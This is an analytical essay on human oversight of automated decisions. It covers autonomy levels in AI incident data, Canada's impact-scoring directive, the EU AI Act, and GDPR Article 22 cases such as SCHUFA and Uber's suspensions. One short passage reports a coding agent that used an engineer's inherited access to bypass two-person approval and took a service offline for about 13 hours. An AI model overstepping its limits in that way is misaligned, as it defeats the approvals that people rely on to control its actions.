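Researchers who catalogue AI failures have to apply these distinctions to news reports that often leave out the relevant facts. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors in filings to the US securities regulator. A language model coded each incident using written rules, which included a question about who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The possible answers were "unknown" and the OECD's four levels, with the lowest renamed "human support".

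Two rules deal with borderline cases. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case, so it is out of the loop if it applies an automatic procedure to every output, such as a threshold or an automatic suspension.

These rules give different answers from the causal test in some of the hard cases. Under the rules, the courier's suspension is out of the loop, even though a manager set the threshold and could revise it. Approving 200 refusals with one click does not put anyone in the loop, because nobody reviewed the cases individually. In both cases, the coding rules come closer to what the affected person would want to know. But they require facts about how reviewers behaved, while the causal test mostly requires facts about how the process works.

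The findings of Allmendinger and colleagues concern disclosure. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before the incident or in its next filing. The researchers do not report how many incidents fell at each level, or how well their coders agreed on the levels. The study is therefore useful here for its rules, but provides no evidence that one level is more dangerous than another.

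Two other collections do give figures by level. Wang and colleagues coded 453 of their incidents as low autonomy, where the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. All twelve types of failure they identified occurred in both groups. The groups differed most in timing. Of the 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. However, Wang and colleagues draw the line between levels differently from the others. Their high-autonomy group includes agents that act only after the user approves, an arrangement that Baum and Laux would call human in the loop.

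Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, examined 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. The share involving actual harm was 8 per cent for assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems, which looks like strong evidence against autonomy. But the registry mixes attacks and failures in real use with vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. Separating them changes the picture:

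| Level shown in the event | All records with actual harm | Attacks and failures in use | Vulnerability reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level, most records of attacks and failures in use involve harm, and the two lower levels have too few of these records for a useful comparison. The fully autonomous group looks worse overall mainly because more than half of its records come from real use, compared with fewer than a tenth for assistants. Kumar and colleagues therefore say they cannot identify an effect of autonomy from their data.

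Incident data have deeper limits for this purpose. Nobody knows how many systems ran at each level without an incident, and organisations seldom publicise a safeguard that worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that major databases draw on news articles and hold mostly high-level information, while developers have fuller records but little incentive to share some of what they find. Decisions about people are probably under-represented too, because a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, whereas the owner of a deleted database will notice the loss. Kumar and colleagues also exclude conventional classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, which rules out many tools for lending, benefits and recruitment.

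### Why the level belongs to a deployment

These researchers draw their lines in different places, but they rate events rather than products. Kumar and colleagues code the authority a system exercised in the event, not the maximum it was advertised as having. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* rate how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident". (Their three levels run in the opposite direction to most scales, with level 1 the most autonomous.) *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running IT services, similarly ranks a system by the strongest thing it does "without a new human decision", however large or fluent its model is.

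A vendor of recruitment software cannot assign its product a single level, because employers can set it up differently. If a recruiter must approve each rejection, a human is in the loop. If the software sends rejections automatically after 24 hours and a recruiter watches the queue, a human is on the loop. If it sends them at once, humans are out of the loop. The vendor can say which settings it offers, but only the employer can say which one it uses and what its staff do.

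A system's level of autonomy can also change without any change to its software. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval that such changes normally required. It then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

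Drift among staff is slower and harder to see. Suppose a recruiter reads every queued rejection in the first month, finds almost nothing wrong, starts to skim, and by the end of the year no longer opens the queue. The recruiter is still on the loop under the causal test, but is out of the loop in practice. If approval is compulsory, refusals still wait for a click, so the reviewer stays in the loop, but the time they spend on each one can shrink until the click is a formality.

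Wang and colleagues warn that people may come to approve decisions without checking them, and may stop supervising a system after months without trouble. They have little direct evidence for the second pattern. Only five of their high-autonomy incidents involve unhealthy dependence on an agent, and the main example is a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver, after months of routine use, had hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. Office staff might plausibly become inattentive more easily than a driver, since a missed error does not endanger them.

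An organisation that records the level only when it buys the software will miss this drift. It could track how many cases staff open, how long they spend on each and how often they change the result. A reviewer who changes almost nothing may have stopped paying attention, or the system may be nearly always right. Having new reviewers judge a random sample of approved cases, without seeing the system's answer, would help to show which.

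## Matching the permitted level to what is at stake

A tool's autonomy level describes how much it decides alone, but not how much it should be allowed to decide. Some governments set that limit by ranking decisions by how much harm a wrong one could do, known as the impact level, and requiring more human control at higher levels. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) calls for formal, fail-safe oversight of high-risk processing and accepts lighter checks for other processing.

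### Canada's four impact levels

Canada applies this principle by scoring automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) sets management rules for the federal government. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires a federal department to score each system before using it on real cases. The score determines whether the system may decide alone. The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, and systems that only advise an official as well as those that decide, according to TBS's consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

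| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Who approves the system at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to none | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone | |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | The system alone | |
| III: high | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
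| IV: very high | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, which would make it harder to approve an output without thinking and call that a decision. At Levels I and II, the draft let the system decide without direct human involvement, but staff would check its quality and could override it.

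### One point either side of the line

The score comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the May 2026 version, 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consulting lawyers, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its raw score. The department then divides the score by 169 to find the impact level.

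Suppose a department plans a system that stops a benefit when a model detects a change in the claimant's circumstances. The department's hypothetical answers to the risk questions receive the following scores.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 33 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 98 | 169 |

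The department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction, because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6. With 61 points, the score stays at 98, or 58 per cent, which is Level III, so an official must make every final decision. With 62, the score falls to 83.3, or 49 per cent, which is Level II, and the system may stop benefits by itself. In one assessment under an earlier version of the tool, a process for logging staff overrides earned one point. If it still does, starting such a log could be enough to remove the requirement that staff make the decision.

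For any raw score from 87 to 99, the mitigation points can determine whether a system may decide alone. The answers to the risk questions can also change the result. Without the deduction, 84 points is just under 50 per cent and 87 is over 51, so three points can be enough to make the difference. TBS also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so missing information can lower a system's level.

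The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, and some of them, such as a good appeal process, limit the harm of a mistake. But an audit trail does not make it easier to live without a benefit. It seems odd that good record-keeping can change whether a person has to consider the case.

### What the points measure

Questions about data carry more weight than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for project, decision and impact, and nothing elsewhere, would have 82 points, or 49 per cent, which places it at Level II. Few real systems would score like this, since almost any decision about a person uses personal data. Still, severity alone cannot trigger the rule that a person must make the decision.

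Data questions also dominated a real case in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The department recalculates employment insurance benefits when it receives new information, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. It planned to use a machine-learning model to predict whether each recalculation in a backlog of older claims would raise, lower or not change the benefit. It would close the cases where the model predicted no change, apart from random spot checks, and officers would concentrate on the others.

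The department's answers scored 30 points. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum at the time as 126, so the system scored 24 per cent, which placed it at Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information or drew on several sources. The department answered "No" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high, and neither answer added any points. Many of these claimants had lost their jobs, so someone else might have answered differently.

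Three more points would have put the system at 26 per cent, in Level II. The department would then have needed an outside expert's review and a public notice, but the system could still have decided alone. An official would have had to make the final decision only if the system had scored about 65 points or more.

### The EU's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their purpose rather than by a score. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. These uses include choosing job applicants, monitoring workers, grading students, assessing creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and examining asylum or visa applications. A tool for one of these purposes is normally high-risk whether it decides alone or advises a person.

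Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a report.
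- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The hypothetical hiring tool that scores 400 applicants would therefore be high-risk, even for the 20 whose applications a recruiter reads. Software that only removed duplicate applications could qualify for the exemption. Without the exclusion for profiling, a developer could avoid the high-risk classification by describing almost any score as preparation for someone else's decision.

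High-risk status does not by itself limit how autonomous a system can be. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a loan refusal, a human on the loop could be enough under Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still restrict the decision.

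In some areas, the EU's stricter rules cover more systems than Canada's but demand less of them. A Canadian model that approves the eligibility of routine study permit extensions is at Level II, "moderate", while the EU lists tools that help authorities examine visa and residence permit applications as high-risk. But a Canadian system at Level III needs a person to make each final decision, while a high-risk system in the EU needs people who are able to intervene.

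These EU duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Council of the EU adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026, as the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

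### Earning autonomy in medicine

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts AI into three classes of its own. Assistive software detects something clinically relevant and leaves the analysis to the doctor. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data, and the doctor interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and produces a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at that point.

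The AMA divides the autonomous class into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment option, and a doctor must act to put it into effect. At level II, it starts the process but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At level III, it starts treatment, and the doctor must take the initiative to contest it. The term "autonomous" can therefore describe software with a human in the loop. The classes also aren't based on potential harm, so a program that checks for a mild rash could share a class with one that looks for cancer. A regulator would need a separate measure of harm to base limits on these classes.

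Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which the state and the company Doctronic announced in January 2026, limits potential harm and tests the system's performance. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines that patients already take. The pilot excludes riskier groups, such as pain medicines and ADHD drugs. Under the launch plan, physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could issue renewals in that class without a physician's prior approval.

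This design accounts for how often the system is wrong, which Canada's scoring does not measure directly. The Canadian benefits department reported that its model identified no-change claims with 90 per cent accuracy, but this was in a free-text answer that was not scored.

However, even if physicians checked 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. This might be acceptable for a medicine whose misuse a doctor would notice at the next visit, but not for one that can do lasting damage within days. The number of early checks should probably depend on the medicine, and some checking should continue after the system starts working alone.

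### Whether higher stakes call for less autonomy

The case for these schemes is that human review is worth more when mistakes are more costly. Suppose a system working alone wrongly refuses a fraction *p* of applicants, and review reduces this to *q*. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong refusal and *D* the average cost of review per case, including the harm caused by waiting. Review does more good than harm if

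(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*.

If review cuts wrong refusals from 4 to 2 per cent of cases, and each one costs the applicant £2,000, review saves an average of £40 per case. That justifies a one-day delay that costs £10 but not a three-week delay that costs £100. A larger loss from a wrong refusal strengthens the case for review only if reviewers reduce errors and the cost of delay does not rise just as fast. For someone waiting for rent money, for example, a wrong refusal and a slow approval may both be disastrous.

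Canada's study permit model shows one way to avoid this problem. Extensions took 162 days on average, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). The model approves the eligibility of routine applicants, but it never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. An officer still checks for matters such as security risks and makes the final decision. The immigration department's assessment gave the model a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. After the deduction for mitigation, the model's score is 29 per cent of the current maximum, well within Level II. The department could therefore have given the model more autonomy than it did.

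Automating only favourable steps answers much of the objection about delay, while a person still considers every refusal. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV does not distinguish between favourable and adverse decisions, so an official must make the final decision even when an approval is urgent. If the rule covered only adverse decisions, it would protect people from refusals that no person had considered, without holding up clear approvals. The main drawback is that people with unusual circumstances would still wait in the slower queue, though that queue should be shorter if officers have fewer routine files.

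The Canadian questionnaire asks about delay, but it can count a reason to automate as a risk. The benefits department answered that it could not deliver the service "in a timely or efficient manner" without its model. That answer added two points to the model's risk score, which moved the system slightly closer to stricter controls.

A scheme that ranks the harm from a single decision can also miss the harm from many small ones. The benefits department said the worst case for its model was classing a case as unchanged when the claimant was due a higher benefit, and it rated the economic impact as little or none. If 90 per cent accuracy meant that one closed case in ten should have changed, closing 100,000 cases would miss 10,000 changes, including some underpayments. An underpaid claimant might never notice, and so might never ask for a recalculation.

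Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about the proportion of clients a department will apply the system to. But a proportion is a poor measure of total harm, since 100 per cent of a small programme may be 500 people and 10 per cent of a large one may be 500,000. The expected number of wrong decisions would be more useful. Even if a system makes many small errors, a person need not decide every case. Checking larger samples of decisions, monitoring for groups with unusually high error rates, and automatically correcting past cases may do more good for the same money.

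### Agencies that score themselves

These schemes also depend on honest and competent answers from organisations that may want to automate. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reported that departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department. Departments did not have to work with the TBS team that runs the process. Benoit Deshaies, one of the team's leaders, said that assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality, and tended to be more robust when departments consulted the team.

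An organisation can honestly misclassify its own system. The benefits department described its model as "partial automation", meaning that it supports an officer's decision. That description fits the cases the model sends to officers, but it fits less well for those the department closes because the model predicts no change, since no officer seems to look at them outside the spot checks. Similarly, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that most employers regarded their automated recruitment tools as decision support, although the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

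Publication helps because outsiders can check the arithmetic and question the answers. Peer review should help more, but Canada requires it only from Level II upwards. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a report confirming compliance with the directive. That official would be answerable for the score but would still work for the department that wants the system.

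The EU has a similar weakness. A developer that thinks its product qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption decides this itself and must document its assessment, though regulators can challenge it later. In both places, regulators could re-score a random sample of the systems that organisations have placed in the lowest category, looking especially closely at those within a few points of the cutoff.

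## What the law counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Article 22 does not apply if there is no decision, if the decision is not based solely on automated processing, or if its effect is not serious enough, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. An employer who calls a recruitment tool "decision support" is also claiming that the legal limits on solely automated decisions do not apply to it.

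Article 22(1) works as a ban, although it is worded as a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in December 2023 that an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never invokes the right. The ban has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. In 2025 the UK Parliament passed an Act that replaces Article 22 with new provisions but keeps the same three elements.

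### When a score is already the decision

The December 2023 ruling was the CJEU's first on Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives its business customers scores estimating how likely consumers are to repay their debts. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

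OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law if only the lender had made a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic of its score, because that duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision. The lender might have the duty but could not fulfil it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be the decision.

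The CJEU held that a credit agency makes a solely automated decision when it calculates a score automatically and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will pay. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected applicants.

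A bank employee's signature on the refusal letter does not necessarily change this, which fits Bygrave's view that calling something advice does not prevent it from being a decision. Oddly, though, the ruling makes the agency's role depend on how each bank uses the score. The agency makes decisions about applicants to a bank that refuses everyone below a cutoff, but it only supplies information to a bank where a loan officer goes through each applicant's income, debts and explanations, even if it does the same calculation for both. It may not know which bank works in which way.

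In his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing writes that credit agencies protect themselves by making customers, such as lenders, promise not to rely solely or to a determining degree on a score. This promise may change how lenders work, or it may only help the agency shift the blame.

Helbing adds that the CJEU judgment has been criticised for not defining how much reliance is enough. The refusal rate alone is a poor guide. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may be following the score, or they may be independently refusing applicants whose files are full of missed payments. Applicants with low scores but otherwise sound files are more revealing. If the bank refuses nearly all of them too, it is probably drawing strongly on the score.

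The reasoning extends beyond credit. In an opinion on AI issued on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems that prepare decisions are comparable to credit agencies, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. The argument seems to apply less to DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, because DWP hides the score or flag from officials, so they cannot use it.

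Lawyers disagree about how much evaluation a process must involve to count as a decision. The UK regulator's guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), excludes merely applying a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. Helbing thinks that even a simple if-then rule can produce a decision if it evaluates something personal, which a lock that only compares fingerprints does not do.

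A delivery company that suspends every courier rated below 4.2 might try to use the ICO's exclusion by arguing that the manager who chose 4.2 made the decision and the software only applied it. The argument looks weak because a customer rating, unlike the brand of a payment card, evaluates a courier's conduct. The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its later decisions.

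### Rankings that settle a later choice

SCHUFA involved one score and one lender, but many decisions about people pass through several stages. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications that arise when such a process mixes human and automated steps. The hypothetical hiring tool that shortlists 20 of 400 applicants and queues rejections for the other 380 can illustrate all five.

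In selective automation, people may give most cases enough attention while software alone decides the rest. A recruiter might carefully study the 20 shortlisted applications while nobody opens the other 380, and the difference would not show up in the average reading time.

It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the cut between 20th and 21st place, the rejection email or the recruiter's choice of whom to interview. Binns and Veale also ask whether "significant" refers to effects that might occur or only to those that do. If possible effects count, the tool makes a significant decision about all 400 applicants, because any of them could have missed out on the job through a low score. Otherwise, it makes one only about the applicants who lose something.

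An early automated stage can also rule out some outcomes even if a person makes the final choice. The recruiter may interview any of the top 20 applicants but will never see the one ranked 21st. A regulator who concentrates on the last step may overlook how much the earlier ones matter. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could draw clear, fair and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic cases.

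They were writing before SCHUFA, which partly clarifies where the decision is made, because an early score can now count as the decision if a later stage draws strongly on it. In hiring, the most workable approach may be to find, for each applicant, the point at which the outcome became fixed. If nobody had considered the application by then, software alone made the decision. The 380 rejections would be solely automated if they were sent without anyone reading the applications. The recruiter's choice among the 20 would not be, as long as the recruiter read the applications instead of following the ranking.

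### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under guidelines that EU regulators issued in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated under Article 22 if the human involvement is merely symbolic, as lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch legal blog, note. Under the guidelines, the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law now has its own definition, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

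The ICO's guidance explains what it thinks "meaningful" requires, but it is not final. The regulator published it as a draft on 31 March 2026 and was still consulting on it in June. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. The Spanish regulator has published a similar test, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises. Together with the German commentary, these documents suggest five things to check about a reviewer:

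- Authority: the reviewer can change the outcome. A recruiter who can confirm a rejection alone, but needs a director's permission to reverse one, has little authority.
- Competence: the reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, its limitations and its risks.
- Information: the reviewer considers the relevant data and factors behind the output. A score without the file is not enough.
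- Time: the reviewer has long enough to deal with the case realistically. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim, as reported at Cigna, would clearly fail.
- Practice: the reviewer does use the power to decide otherwise. Helbing argues that having room to decide is not enough if the reviewer never exercises any judgement of their own.

Helbing treats a high rate of agreement with the system as a sign that the decision is automated, but not as proof, so there is no quota of reversals to meet. He suggests that staff should have to justify following the system's proposal. If they must explain only their departures from it, agreeing is always less work, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree.

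The Spanish regulator also asks about the reviewer's independence, including whether pressure from the organisation or automation bias discourages them from questioning the output. An employer could create such pressure by setting a recruiter a target of 300 applications a day, even if the recruiter has full formal authority.

Under the ICO's draft, a decision about someone is solely automated if no person considers the case before the decision applies, while it can still change. A person must be involved in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A good appeal process is not enough either, because it comes after the decision, and neither is having a clerk type in the data, because the clerk does not consider the case.

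In one of the ICO's examples, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and the decision is solely automated because nobody reviews the result. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO considers the manager's involvement meaningful, so this decision is not solely automated. The case for meaningful involvement would be weaker if the manager always sent the warning without asking why the employee was late.

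These requirements do not match the autonomy levels. One-click approval of a batch would probably fail them even though a person is in the loop. A supervisor on the loop might meet them by reading every refusal during a 24-hour waiting period and stopping the bad ones. Helbing says that just deciding not to intervene does not count as human involvement.

### Which effects are significant

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by refusing a benefit or imposing a fine. A "similarly significant" effect is a vaguer category. The ICO describes it as an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. A survey of European case law by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022) found that whether an effect qualifies depends on several factors and has to be assessed case by case.

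Refusal of credit is the clearest example. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before its articles, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Helbing reports a prevailing view that refusing someone a contract does not change their legal position, but that refusing a loan can still be similarly significant, notably when the person has no reasonable alternative. The recital does not require the lack of an alternative, and in SCHUFA the CJEU found that the score affected the applicant significantly "at the very least".

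Rejecting a job applicant should usually count too, since the same recital lists online recruitment without human intervention. But Helbing's commentary generally places automated pre-selection below the threshold because it only prepares a later human decision. That reasoning fits the 20 applicants a recruiter goes on to consider, but not the other 380, since no human will make a later decision about them. EU data protection regulators have chosen recruitment for their joint enforcement in 2027, which may produce a clearer answer.

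The effect of a short suspension depends on its length and on how much the person needs the income. The ICO says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant because of the impact on someone's finances. By analogy, a ten-minute lock while a driver uploads a new licence is probably too minor, while three days without work could mean missing the rent. An employer often cannot know in advance which workers a suspension would significantly affect. In such cases, the ICO advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who will be significantly affected and who will not.

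Work allocation is harder because each decision is so small. Missing one ride may cost a driver a few euros, but thousands of automated offers determine most of the driver's income. A company could argue that Article 22 refers to "a decision" and that no single offer is significant. But in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summons in a Dutch class action against Uber, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automated ride allocation and pay setting both breach Article 22.

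The foundation's economists estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset began earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK dataset, the figures were 66.7 per cent and £5,337. These are a claimant's preliminary estimates and do not establish that automation caused the losses, but they show why judging each ride separately could miss a large effect.

Personalised prices fall on both sides of the threshold. The ICO lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may significantly affect someone's choices. Helbing thinks minor price differences do not qualify but a prohibitive price might, because it can exclude a person as effectively as a refusal. Charging a customer 3 per cent more for shoes is therefore unlikely to count, but quoting an unaffordable price for essential insurance might.

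Personalised advertising usually has too little effect to count as significant, and the ICO takes a similar view of film recommendations. But marketing can also involve a more serious decision. In one ICO example, a bank's algorithm uses a customer's spending and repayment history to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit, which determines how much the customer can borrow. The ICO also warns that a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for someone at risk, such as a child.

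Sources also disagree about whether the rules cover favourable decisions. Helbing says that Article 22 covers only adverse ones, so a system may approve a request in full without triggering the ban. The ICO's draft lists "approving or refusing" a benefit as an example of a legal effect. If a system automatically approves a request for a Universal Credit advance in full, Article 22 would not apply on Helbing's reading, but under the ICO's draft the approval could be a solely automated decision that needs safeguards.

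### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest case on these rules began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered automated disconnections, poor information and transfers of data outside the EU. Because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation in cooperation with the CNIL.

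The AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. On 21 August 2026 it announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, over automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022.

The AP's findings concern Uber's automated deactivation of drivers' accounts. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated an account when they flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low. If the low ratings persisted, the systems deactivated the account permanently. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about automatic decision-making. Uber has since stopped the violations.

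Sterling reports in the Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that suspicion could arise when the software inferred that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Both are judgements about motive and could be wrong. For example, a driver may take a detour because a road is closed. A person could find this out in minutes by asking the driver, but software that has only the route data may not.

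The AP found that all three elements of Article 22(1) were present. Deactivating an account was a decision. The AP found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention", so the decision was solely automated. It was significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money through Uber. The law did not stop Uber from scoring its drivers or removing some of them, but on these findings Uber was wrong to do so before anyone had considered the case.

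Uber disputes several of these points. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It also pointed to human reviews and drivers' opportunity to appeal.

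Uber's most relevant legal argument is that the suspensions were brief, because their length helps determine whether their effect was significant. A court would need to know how long they lasted and how much income drivers lost. The figure of 126 helps Uber less, because it covers one ground for deactivation in one of the five years and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

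The AP says that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, and Uber says this never happened. Even if Uber proves its point, the finding on temporary suspensions could still stand. Uber's later policy changes may affect the size of the fine, but they cannot change what happened between 2018 and 2022. A chance to appeal afterwards would not make the original suspension any less automated.

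The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after a €1.2 billion penalty against Meta. It equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The AP did not say how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much for the poor information. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The appeals could take several years, according to the MLex report *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026).

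### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

Uber had already lost a related argument in court on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had notified the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, nobody at Uber had spoken to them or heard their side. The drivers wanted the data behind the decision, and their right to an explanation of its logic depended on whether the decision was solely automated.

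Uber replied that a team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court overturned the lower court's finding that people were involved. Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples of temporarily blocked drivers whom the team had contacted before deciding whether to make the block permanent, and no figures on how many there were.

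The ruling makes the regulators' test more concrete. Uber could name a team, a place and a procedure, but it could not show that the team's work made a difference. The drivers had no access to Uber's internal files, so they could hardly have proved that it didn't. An organisation that wants to rely on human review would therefore be wise to keep a record of each review, including whether anyone heard the person affected.

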